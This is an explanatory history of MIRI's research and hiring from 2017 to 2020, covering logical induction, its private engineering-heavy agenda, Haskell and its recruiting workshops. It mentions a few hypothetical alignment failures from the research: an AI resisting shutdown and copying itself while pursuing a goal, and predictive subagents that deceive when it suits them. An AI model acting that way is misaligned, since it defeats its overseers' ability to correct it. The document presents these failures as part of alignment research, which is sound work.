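# MIRI's research expansion and nondisclosed-by-default policy, 2017–2020

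## What was MIRI, and what did its researchers do before 2017?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe once it becomes more capable than people. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy line of research, set out to hire about ten people for it, and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the push had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated those words in a later account of its history. Few people outside the organisation have seen the work, so most of what can be said about it relies on MIRI's own descriptions. MIRI's earlier research is public, and it shows what the staff counted as progress and why they had found it so hard to hire.

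### Founding and leadership

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption when he first looked closely at how to make such a system behave well, and around 2003 the institute turned to that problem instead. From about 2006 to 2012, by MIRI's account, it mostly built communities around reducing threats to humanity's survival and improving reasoning in general. It began full-time technical research only in 2013. It also changed its name that year, according to Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that reviewed MIRI in 2016.

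Luke Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Soares succeeded him. Malo Bourgon became chief operating officer in 2016. By spring 2017 Soares had handed staff management to Bourgon to have more time for research, though he still set the organisation's strategy, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Yudkowsky worked on research throughout.

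### Alignment, and why MIRI wanted theory

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares (2015) illustrated it with a system built to carry out whatever plan it predicts will soonest lead to a cure for cancer. If the system is intelligent enough, the best plan by that measure may involve kidnapping people for experiments, resisting shutdown and making backup copies of itself. The system could do this without malice, because it follows what its developers wrote and they left out most of what they cared about. MIRI was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because such a system might outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to correct it.

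Part of the worry came from how developers build modern AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the standard training method, gradient descent, a computer measures the error in the network's output, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. No one writes the network's internal workings by hand. Nate Soares (2018) compared this process with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced brains that want things merely correlated with doing so, such as sweet food. People later invented birth control, which works against passing on genes. A network trained hard on one target might similarly end up pursuing another.

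In its October 2016 fundraising case, MIRI described the possible smarter-than-human systems as widely varied, with only a small share that anyone could align. Its staff thought developers were unlikely to build an alignable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and they doubted that the machine learning of the time would provide that understanding. This premise is contestable, and much of MIRI's later history depends on it. Someone who expects ordinary engineering practice to make AGI safe, or who expects gradient descent to produce AGI directly within a few years, has much less reason to fund the kind of theory MIRI went on to produce.

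### Agent Foundations and deconfusion

MIRI set out that theory in 2014 as a research agenda called Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should reason and decide. A real AI system is embedded in the sense that it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Textbook models of rational choice instead put the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. An embedded system is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a full model of it, and it has to reason about itself and perhaps about successors smarter than it is.

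Several of the agenda's problems follow from this. One is how an agent should choose between two actions. It has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, but if the agent is a deterministic program, only one of those outputs is logically possible, and it is unclear what it means to ask about the other. Another problem, which MIRI called Vingean reflection, is how a reasoner can justifiably trust a smarter reasoner whose thoughts it cannot follow in detail. In a public question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) said its questions generally took the form of how one would achieve a particular outcome at all, given some capability such as unlimited computing power. Whether the answer would run on an actual machine mattered much less. In the same year MIRI added a second agenda, led by the researcher Jessica Taylor and closer to existing machine learning. MIRI (2016) planned to divide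 its time between the two.

MIRI's staff called the goal of this work deconfusion, which Soares defined as making a topic clear enough that one can think about it without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which gives eight equals zero. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members one to one. Adding eight new items to the front of an endless list gives a list that still pairs off perfectly with the original, so the two have the same size. Subtraction has no single answer for infinite sizes, so subtracting infinity from both sides is not a legitimate step, and the paradox disappears. At twenty, Soares could think clearly about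 infinity without Cantor's talent because he had learned the concepts. People can pass this kind of clarity on to others, and he hoped MIRI could produce some about "optimization" and about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

Soares published this account in 2018, after the research discussed here was done, so one might suspect that he made the story tidier in hindsight.

 

Taylor's remarks in the 2016 question-and-answer session are somewhat reassuring on that point. Taylor said that the ideal MIRI researcher takes a thorny philosophical problem and formalises parts of it mathematically, which is the same activity without the later name.

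### Logical induction

The result MIRI's staff cited most often was logical induction, which concerns uncertainty about mathematics. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) called it possibly the organization's most significant technical result to date. The unproven twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, illustrates the problem. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, it seemed reasonable to believe the conjecture a little more. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Logical Induction* that standard probability theory gives no way to work out how much more.

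Uncertainty about a hidden coin toss is empirical, and only looking at the coin resolves it. Uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is logical, because the answer follows from the definition of π and a person who doesn't know it just hasn't done the calculation. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", since any statement implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation, so the theory can't describe a reasoner who needs time to think.

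Garrabrant and his co-authors replaced that ideal with a market. Every mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the share's price that day, Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proved statements. The traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell at the posted prices. If a trader buys Tᵢ shares of φ on each day i, its holdings on day n are worth

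Σ Tᵢ × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)), summed over days 1 to n,

where W(φ) is 1 or 0, according to whether φ is true in some scenario W that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if this value, across all days and all such scenarios, has a floor but no ceiling: limited possible losses, unlimited possible gains. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably fast program) can exploit its prices.

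The digits of π show what this one condition achieves. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, and as far as anyone knows no fast program can predict which. Suppose the reasoner repeatedly prices the statement "the nth digit is a 7" at 7 cents. A simple trader can keep buying at that price, never holding more than one unsettled share, and collect on average 10 cents for every 7 it spends. Its profits grow without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price for these statements must approach 10 cents. Similar arguments show that if a fast program can write down a series of provable statements, their prices approach $1, often long before the theorem-prover reaches them.

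Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such a reasoner can exist by giving an algorithm for one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it chooses not to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices that prevent the combined trader from making unlimited profits. The co-authors had collected 17 properties from the literature that people wanted in a good reasoner about mathematics. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. Some of the rest were unattainable because certain combinations of the properties are provably impossible.

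The algorithm is close to useless as software, and the paper states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Its inventors described its running time as abysmal. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and no one can compute how long that is. It also has no way of choosing which questions to work on.

MIRI valued logical induction anyway. Soares said in 2018 that a few years earlier nobody could write down a theory of how, even in principle, to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and that now somebody could. That change excited him more than the particular theorems did. The inventors had been somewhat more hopeful about practical uses. They expected game theorists and economists to replace models that assume perfect reasoners with logical inductors, and they hoped their algorithm would eventually lead to practical ones. The result also helped MIRI's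 own research agenda. MIRI had seen no major advance on Vingean reflection since late 2012 and had planned to give it less attention in 2016. Then logical inductors, which learn to trust their own future beliefs without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference, solved several of its open problems. In 2015 Soares had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. By October 2016 he credited logical induction with progress on two, perhaps three.

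Outside reviewers were less favourable. For its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy commissioned reports from eight academics, consulted four technical advisers, and had a staff member spend about 100 hours on the agenda. The review examined five recent results, four of them about logical uncertainty. With one clear exception, a paper on machine-checked proofs, the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. However, the academics never saw logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without far more conversation than they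 had time for. That may well be true of work whose product is a new way of thinking, but it leaves donors with very little evidence for judging the work.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after $500,000 in 2016, largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its advisers remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but they now thought it had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

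### A small team that grew slowly

A small team did this work. At the start of 2015, the research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Four researchers joined that year, including Taylor and Scott Garrabrant, and Soares moved to running the organisation, so the team grew to six. In October 2016, MIRI had seven technical research staff and seven contractors. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016.

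MIRI planned to expand gradually to 13–17 research staff on a budget of $3–4 million a year, and then hold steady. According to Open Philanthropy, the staff would include nine core researchers and four to eight people in supporting roles. Hiring was behind schedule from the start. In mid-2015 MIRI had aimed for a core team of about ten, but in March 2017 it had seven research fellows and assistants and expected to reach ten within three or four months.

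The delay was partly due to a lack of money. Open Philanthropy had decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year that would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, and MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser fell about $160,000 short of its basic target. But MIRI also spent less than it had budgeted in 2016, which it attributed to hiring fewer new researchers than planned. It left a post for a type theorist (a specialist in the logic behind some programming languages) unfilled while it trained other recruits. It also lost a $75,000 grant for a joint project with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell because the partners could not fill the postdoctoral position in time.

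The demands of MIRI's research made suitable people rare. Soares wrote that MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and that it had required an extremely close fit in research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer. A manager can assign a well-defined piece of an established problem and check the result, but nobody could have assigned logical induction that way before 2016, because much of the achievement was finding the right condition to impose. Recruits had to find such questions largely on their own. In MIRI's question-and-answer session, Soares said the ideal researcher would also have a personal view of how to solve the whole alignment problem and let it guide their daily work.

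One good hire could matter a great deal under those conditions. Garrabrant joined in December 2015 and had the central idea of logical induction within a year. Researchers like him were hard to find, and when MIRI changed course in 2017, it also began looking for software engineers, whom it expected to be much easier to hire (MIRI 2017).

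## What were the new research directions, and why did MIRI begin them?

In April 2017, MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had believed, and that they would spend the year on some new safety research that was still "very preliminary and exploratory". The new research directions began with this work. MIRI first described their content in November 2018, when Nate Soares briefly described three themes and said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. The only other public information is a handful of later remarks by staff and some guesses by outsiders.

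### Why the staff expected AGI sooner

The most specific evidence was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Within a few months, fairly general algorithms running on a great deal of computing power had gone from losing to the weakest professional players to dominating the strongest. AlphaGo worried MIRI's staff because they did not consider it a large conceptual advance. Existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when DeepMind scaled them up to a game in which human experts depend on pattern recognition. The staff concluded that machines might need fewer new ideas than expected to rival people in other domains.

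The rest of the evidence concerned the AI field as a whole. Research had become more exciting and better funded, which would probably attract more talented people, including students who had not yet chosen a career. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, had made AGI their stated goal, and such groups showed clearer signs of becoming profitable. Researchers in general also seemed more willing to think about AGI.

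MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035. MIRI published no numbers for these estimates.

MIRI concluded that slow lines of research would have less time to pay off and that AGI was more likely to share features with the machine learning of the time. It began to look for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. Soares expected fewer new public results than in the previous two years. On a five-point scale, he had scored progress on logical uncertainty at 5 in both 2015 and 2016, and he predicted a 2 for 2017. MIRI would keep the exploratory work private until at least late 2017, partly because staff could not tell whether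 it would also help research into making AI systems more capable.

### Why shorter timelines led away from neural networks

Although they expected AGI to resemble current machine learning, MIRI's researchers began to look for a replacement for its standard training method. MIRI explained why in its December 2017 fundraising post by reasoning backwards from a good outcome for humanity (MIRI 2017). In the most likely success it could imagine, a responsible project would use AGI for a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, enough to end the period in which someone else might build a catastrophic system. The project's developers would need what MIRI called a white-box understanding of their system. This meant knowing which problem each part was working on and how the parts interacted, much as a security engineer can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses.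 MIRI did not expect developers to gain this understanding of most designs afterwards without delays of several years. It therefore thought leading groups had to steer towards understandable designs early, and it wanted its research to help them do so.

On this reasoning, a shorter timeline makes an alternative to opaque systems more urgent but leaves less time to find one. Someone could accept all the evidence about AlphaGo and still conclude that safety researchers should study neural networks, since those are what companies will build. Soares partly acknowledged this in 2018, writing that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. By starting the new research directions, MIRI was betting that enough time remained for a different approach to matter.

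Timelines were only one reason for the change. In 2015, MIRI had discussed running several research programmes at once if it could ever support a larger team, and by the end of 2017 it had the money to try. The reassessment of April 2017 also gave priority to ideas that already existed. Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares had each contributed distinct ideas, although MIRI did not publish which were whose. Fallenstein began the predecessor of the work about three years before the November 2018 announcement, when her colleagues did not know whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. At least one direction drew heavily on alternatives that Soares had considered in 2015.

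MIRI (2018) called 2017 a big transitional year because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. Work on Agent Foundations continued alongside them. Soares said both approached the same sort of problem from different angles, and warned that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. The aim was still deconfusion, but the researchers would now pursue it by building software to test their intuitions, along with the infrastructure to repeat such tests quickly.

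### A replacement for gradient descent

The most ambitious theme was the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which MIRI wanted to make transparent and alignable from the beginning. In machine learning, optimization usually means reducing a measured error, as gradient descent does. The following toy example, which is not from MIRI, shows what gradient descent does not determine.

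Suppose a model computes its output as w × input + b, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The error is

E = (2w + b − 6)².

At each step, gradient descent subtracts from each parameter a small multiple of the error's slope with respect to that parameter. The slopes are 4(2w + b − 6) for w and 2(2w + b − 6) for b. With a multiple of 0.1, one step from w = 0, b = 0 leads to w = 2.4, b = 1.2, and one step from w = 0, b = 5 leads to w = 0.4, b = 5.2. The error is zero in both cases, so the two models are equally good by the only measure used in training, but given the input 10, the first returns 25.2 and the second returns 9.2.

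A second training example would settle the matter for a model with two parameters, but large networks have vastly more, and no set of examples covers every situation a powerful system might meet. Training rewards the right outputs on the examples but does little to determine how the network produces them. Soares's comparison with evolution is based on this problem. A more alignable foundation would presumably give developers some control over the finished system's aims, or at least let them check what those aims are.

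Soares wanted the new foundations to be broadly applicable in the same way as gradient descent, and for some of the same reasons, though he did not require them to beat machine learning on speed, computational efficiency or ease of use. Gradient descent works on images, text and games because it needs little more than an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. Many elegant methods work on small, well-defined problems, so requiring breadth made the task much harder. Soares wrote that many ways of attempting it were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he believed that MIRI's own had a chance.

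MIRI published no algorithm, proof or demonstration for this theme. Soares mentioned that the staff were investigating optimization algorithms, and said the algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. So some candidate methods existed in some form by late 2018, but outsiders do not know whether anyone had run them or on what problems. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he described the private research that had excited him most as an attempt to develop "new pragmatically-feasible foundations for alignable AI" that did not depend on gradient descent. The word "feasible" suggests he hoped for something people could eventually use, unlike the logical induction algorithm.

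Even the word "optimization" was ambiguous. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader, John Maxwell, pointed out that machine learning researchers almost always use the word for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the algorithms for the two had little in common. MIRI's theme could therefore refer to a new way of training systems, a new design for the part of a system that pursues goals, or both. The comparison with gradient descent fits a training method, and the concern with alignability fits an agent design.

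### Thinking that people can inspect

A second theme was to find "parts of cognition that can be very transparent as cognition". A neural network is already transparent as arithmetic, since its developers can read every parameter and intermediate number. But they usually cannot tell what those numbers contribute to the network's thinking, such as whether a particular group represents a plan, a memory or a guess about the user.

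Older AI programs had less of this problem. In the approach nicknamed GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI", programmers wrote the symbols and rules themselves, so a line of the program might state that all birds have wings. Anyone could read such programs, but they did poorly at tasks like vision, where nobody can write down the rules. Neural networks are subsymbolic, which means their individual elements have no readable meaning of this kind. Soares wanted the transparent parts to be neither GOFAI nor cut off from subsymbolic processing. He was looking for something between the two but did not describe what it would look like.

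Later work by others illustrates why MIRI wanted to design for transparency from the start. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain how language models with only two to four layers decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He described the attempt years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who had worked as an engineer on MIRI's private research. Greenblatt said he had split each model's calculation into the effects of single words, then corrections for pairs of words, and so on. He found a great many small heuristics, including one that gave a word more weight if it was capitalised. He could find no clear way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

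Shlegeris suspected that this difficulty arises because neural networks have no useful level of description between the raw arithmetic and the behaviour. Biologists have such a level in proteins. The atoms in a protein are attached to each other and interact far more with one another than with the rest of the cell, so biologists can reason about whole proteins without following each atom. If Shlegeris was right, researchers who start with a trained network may never get the kind of account that MIRI thought developers would need. The evidence comes from small models and one team, and Greenblatt called some of his own methods rough. Both men also said that researchers at the AI company Anthropic were more optimistic about explaining networks after training. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's experience supports MIRI's diagnosis to some extent, but gives no reason to think MIRI's remedy would have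 worked.

Charlie Steiner, another reader of the 2018 announcement, doubted that any choice of model could avoid complexity, since a model that recognises cats has to be complicated. As a possible remedy, he guessed that a designer might arrange that complexity into reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with relatively few connections between them. MIRI's staff did not confirm or reject the idea in that discussion. They also never named the parts of cognition they had in mind, or explained how a readable part would exchange information with an unreadable one.

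### Experiments on deeper alignment problems

MIRI also planned to experiment with alignment problems "deeper than problems that have previously been put into computational environments", meaning simulated settings where researchers watch what a program does. Such experiments are useful because a team that can reproduce a failure on a small scale can change one thing at a time, and may discover that its theory of the failure was wrong.

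Soares contrasted this with work that makes current systems more robust by measures such as how often a network misclassifies an altered image. He thought even major progress on such measures would leave a similarly built AGI too opaque to align. More fundamentally, people lacked clear concepts for discussing how a trained network comes to pursue a goal of its own. One question he used to attract recruits was whether there is a loophole-free way to cap the amount of optimization inside an optimizer.

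MIRI did not name the problems it worked on in software, but its public research from the same period shows which problems its staff considered deep. In the spring of 2017, according to MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant were studying how a reasoning procedure such as Solomonoff induction might give rise to misaligned subagents. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives simpler programs more weight. Some of those programs could contain agents that predict accurately until a false prediction serves their purposes. A small, finite version of this situation might be possible to build, and would be a natural candidate for the private experiments. There is no public evidence that MIRI chose it.

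Soares mentioned only one specific result, and it was theoretical. While focusing on the new research, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, an Agent Foundations problem about how an agent can justifiably build successors that reason as it does. He took this as a sign that work in one area was starting to help with work in others that had looked unrelated.

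Staff later said a little about their day-to-day work. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, from November 2019, Shlegeris described his technical job as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things related to it. A month later, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares's example of how progress felt, in which the staff would notice that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed quite different. Order theory is the mathematics of relations such as "less than or equal to", including those where some pairs cannot be ranked. Soares added "or something along those lines", so the example may not describe an actual result.

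It is unclear from these remarks whether MIRI had one main project or several. The 2018 announcement described a collection of directions based on three people's ideas, but by 2020 Soares was writing about "that project", and Shlegeris later recalled working on "the big thing" that MIRI had been doing. It seems likely that one project, probably the alternative to gradient descent, took up much of the engineers' time. However, Soares was describing only the research that excited him most, and MIRI never published how it divided its staff's time.

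### Haskell and type theory

All of the new approaches used high-level theoretical abstractions to help the staff reason clearly about the systems they built. For the same reason, the staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language. A Haskell program consists mostly of functions whose outputs depend only on their inputs, so a programmer can work out what a function does without tracking what the rest of the program has changed.

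Haskell also has a strict type system. A type is a kind of data, such as a number or a list of names, and a program called the compiler checks that all the types fit together before the code can run. Type theory is the branch of logic and computer science that studies such systems. The most expressive ones have dependent types, which can include a particular value, such as the length of a list. MIRI told applicants in 2019 that experience with dependent types was useful for its Haskell work.

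The following example is an illustration and not MIRI's code. To combine two lists of numbers into what mathematicians call a dot product, one multiplies the first items together, then the second items, and so on, and adds up the results. The operation makes sense only if the lists have the same length. With ordinary Haskell lists, a programmer who uses the standard function for pairing items can enter 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, 7 by mistake. The function silently drops the 7, and the program returns 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. A programmer can prevent this by including the length in the type:

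```haskell
dot :: Vec n Double -> Vec n Double -> Double
```

In this line, the function `dot` takes two lists of n numbers each, for any length n, and returns a single number. The compiler rejects code that passes it a list of three and a list of four, because n would have to equal both 3 and 4. Nobody has to think of testing that case. If the lists come from a file and their lengths are unknown in advance, the programmer has to write a check that the lengths match before the compiler will accept the call.

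This understandably appealed to people who wanted AI systems whose important properties developers could state and verify. Type theory is also closely connected to mathematical proof, because in suitable systems a type can express a theorem and a program of that type is a proof of it. But the compiler checks only what the programmer has expressed in a type, so a version of `dot` that always returned zero would satisfy the line above. Ruling out a misaligned system in the same way would require a precise definition of alignment, and MIRI had begun the research because nobody had one. The staff could use types to keep their reasoning consistent, but they would still have to find the right concepts themselves.

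### Edward Kmett's language project

Edward Kmett, MIRI's best-known Haskell programmer, worked mostly outside the new research directions. MIRI (2018) announced in November 2018 that it had hired him. He maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on, and was best known for popularising lenses, which are tools for accessing one part of a large data structure and describing changes to it. Jaan Tallinn, a long-time donor, provided the initial funding for his position.

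Kmett divided his time between recruiting and a project he had been developing on his own. He wanted to build a new language and supporting infrastructure that would make it easier to write very complex programs with known desirable properties. According to MIRI, he hoped to make languages that were both highly reliable and highly efficient. Soares considered this very ambitious, but he would have felt better about the world if such languages existed and allowed strong formal guarantees.

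Kmett's project was public and used similar ideas, but MIRI stated that his work was independent of the new directions and not part of its core focus. About 16 months after he started working with MIRI, however, Kmett wrote that he worked "around the edges" and sometimes helped with a private project close to his expertise. He also offered colleagues software libraries to build on and new ways to frame a problem. He felt that part of his own work didn't function in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. He later became head of software at Groq, which makes AI hardware.

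### "More scalable in researcher hours"

MIRI justified hiring engineers by claiming that progress on the new directions was "more scalable in researcher hours". Soares explained that this meant MIRI now believed it could efficiently turn the work of excellent engineers from a variety of backgrounds into research progress. MIRI had made a stronger version of the claim a year earlier, when it set a goal of adding about ten research staff. It expected its ability to use extra money well to grow roughly in proportion to the number of researchers and engineers it added, and it did not expect to run out of top-priority work for them.

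MIRI gave several reasons. Experiments need people to implement them, and a software engineer can do this without the independence that MIRI demanded of pure researchers. Soares also wrote that the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than Agent Foundations did. The staff believed they knew the area well enough to relax their requirements on research taste, although they still wanted people whose taste was fairly close to their own. Engineers would also get clear feedback, because they could check whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had a proof. Finally, the staff felt that their intuitions were becoming easier to pass on, apply across problems and make concrete.

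The need for implementation is a plausible reason, as it would be for any research that involves a lot of software. The point about feedback is weaker, because code can pass a type checker without teaching anyone anything about alignment. Soares wrote that, for the time being, people had to judge the deconfusion behind MIRI's results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. An engineer could learn within minutes that a program was consistent but still depend on a few senior researchers to judge whether it mattered.

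Soares also expected that stating the alignment problem precisely would be a "serial challenge", in which people must resolve some confusions before they can resolve others. More engineers could finish each experiment sooner, but they could not begin the next one until someone understood enough to decide what it should be.

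## How did MIRI try to grow, and how far did it get?

In December 2017, MIRI announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It had about eleven research staff at the time, judging by its later figures. Ten more would have nearly doubled the team and taken it past the 13–17 people at which MIRI had once planned to stop growing.

MIRI had just made its first engineering hires. Jesse Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked for four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search startup. MIRI looked mainly for programming ability and shared values, and was generally willing to pay excellent candidates whatever salary they needed to accept.

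### The hiring bar

A year later, in *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) asked for "high-end Google programmer levels of capability" but not for a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. Far more people could meet this standard than could do Agent Foundations research. MIRI continued to hire for Agent Foundations, but much more slowly, and it mostly hired people its staff already knew.

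MIRI still set a high bar for applicants, who had to think naturally in mathematics or code and take the confusions around alignment seriously. They also had to live in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. Programmers this good had other well-paid options, and Soares warned that MIRI would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job.

MIRI hired people without research careers. Seraphina Nix was finishing an undergraduate degree in mathematics when MIRI announced she would join. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI.

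### How many people joined

Hiring started slowly. When MIRI launched its fundraiser in November 2018, halfway through the two years, it had added two research staff and still called ten hires a "doable (though ambitious)" goal (MIRI 2018). Within days it announced a third, the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, who joined Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor. In its review of 2018, published the following year, MIRI lowered its forecast to between six and eight hires by the end of 2019, though it thought nine or ten were still possible.

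In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that its research staff had grown by eight. Five of the eight joined in the second year. A ninth, Nix, would start in February 2020 and bring the team to 20. That total included a new staff member who was still on a six-month trial. MIRI therefore came close to its target.

MIRI also wrote that it had doubled its research team in two years, though growth from about eleven people to nineteen is less than double. The starting figure assumes that "up eight" is a net increase. If MIRI counted only arrivals, any departures would mean that the team started larger and grew by less. Departures could matter in a group this small. In 2017, the researchers working on MIRI's machine learning agenda left for other projects, and the team grew by fewer people than MIRI had budgeted for.

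Some hires did not work mainly on the new research directions. Kmett had his own programming-language project. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, planned to continue his public research on a different approach to alignment called amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. MIRI counted both as research staff, so the new directions gained fewer people than the total number of research hires.

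MIRI nevertheless wanted to continue at the same pace. It planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and still believed that more researchers and engineers would speed up its work. Soares reported in the same fundraising post that progress in 2019 had been slower than he expected.

### How MIRI found candidates

MIRI first tried training engineers itself. In the summer of 2017, it ran trials in which software engineers spent several months preparing to become research engineers. According to its review of that year, MIRI hired one of them as a result. MIRI also got recruiting help from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who had co-founded the drug-discovery company Recursion Pharmaceuticals and later joined MIRI's board.

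From February 2018, MIRI recruited mainly through a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. Each workshop lasted four and a half days and was free to attend. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with MIRI's recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably above its technical hiring bar. Participants discussed the risks from AI, learned some of CFAR's techniques and talked at length with staff.

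The workshops also let MIRI and the participants get to know each other over several days of conversation. Research groups often find good colleagues by working with them informally, and Soares expected MIRI to have fewer chances to do this because it kept most of its research private.

MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. Four participants became interns and one joined full-time that year. MIRI estimated that about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, later put attendance at about 15 people per workshop. If the 2018 workshops were about that size, roughly 120 people attended.

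Some of the others joined later. By the end of 2019, MIRI was drawing most of its hires and job trials from the workshops. But the estimate of ten good prospects was probably too optimistic, since MIRI added only six research staff from all sources between the end of 2018 and February 2020.

But MIRI's own hires are an incomplete measure of the workshops' results. Several participants from 2018 went to work at other AI safety organisations, and Salamon stressed that the organisers wanted people to pursue a variety of careers in the field. MIRI was satisfied enough to run eight more workshops in 2019 and plan ten for 2020.

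Internships let MIRI assess candidates for longer. It hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months, and attributed roughly $170,000 of its unplanned spending that year to them. If that was the whole cost, each intern cost about $7,500 a month. MIRI had raised its pay to attract interns with engineering skills, who had good offers elsewhere. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two by the time it published its review. One hire from nine interns would have been a much higher rate than the workshops achieved, but several of the interns had already attended a workshop, so the internships were partly a later stage of the same recruitment process.

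The AI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI also ran with CFAR, was better suited to mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations. In 2018 it lasted two and a half weeks and attracted more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places a year earlier. The increase did little to help MIRI find engineers, because the programme served a different part of its research.

Finally, MIRI offered grants to skilled people who needed three to six months away from their jobs to retrain for work on alignment. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 for these grants. MIRI made two in 2018, totaling $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups working on AI. MIRI did not report hiring either recipient, though the grants may have been useful to the field.

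### What applicants experienced

Two unsuccessful applicants later described the process. One of them, Arthur, was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines, and had some programming experience. He wrote in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* that he applied after Shlegeris urged people to consider working at MIRI if they were software engineers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

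He first took an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Then he had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second of them technical. MIRI invited him to a workshop in California and gave him a programming task to complete in 14 hours over two days. It paid him more for two hours of this work than a French doctoral student earned in a day. About half a week after the workshop, MIRI told him it would not go ahead with an internship.

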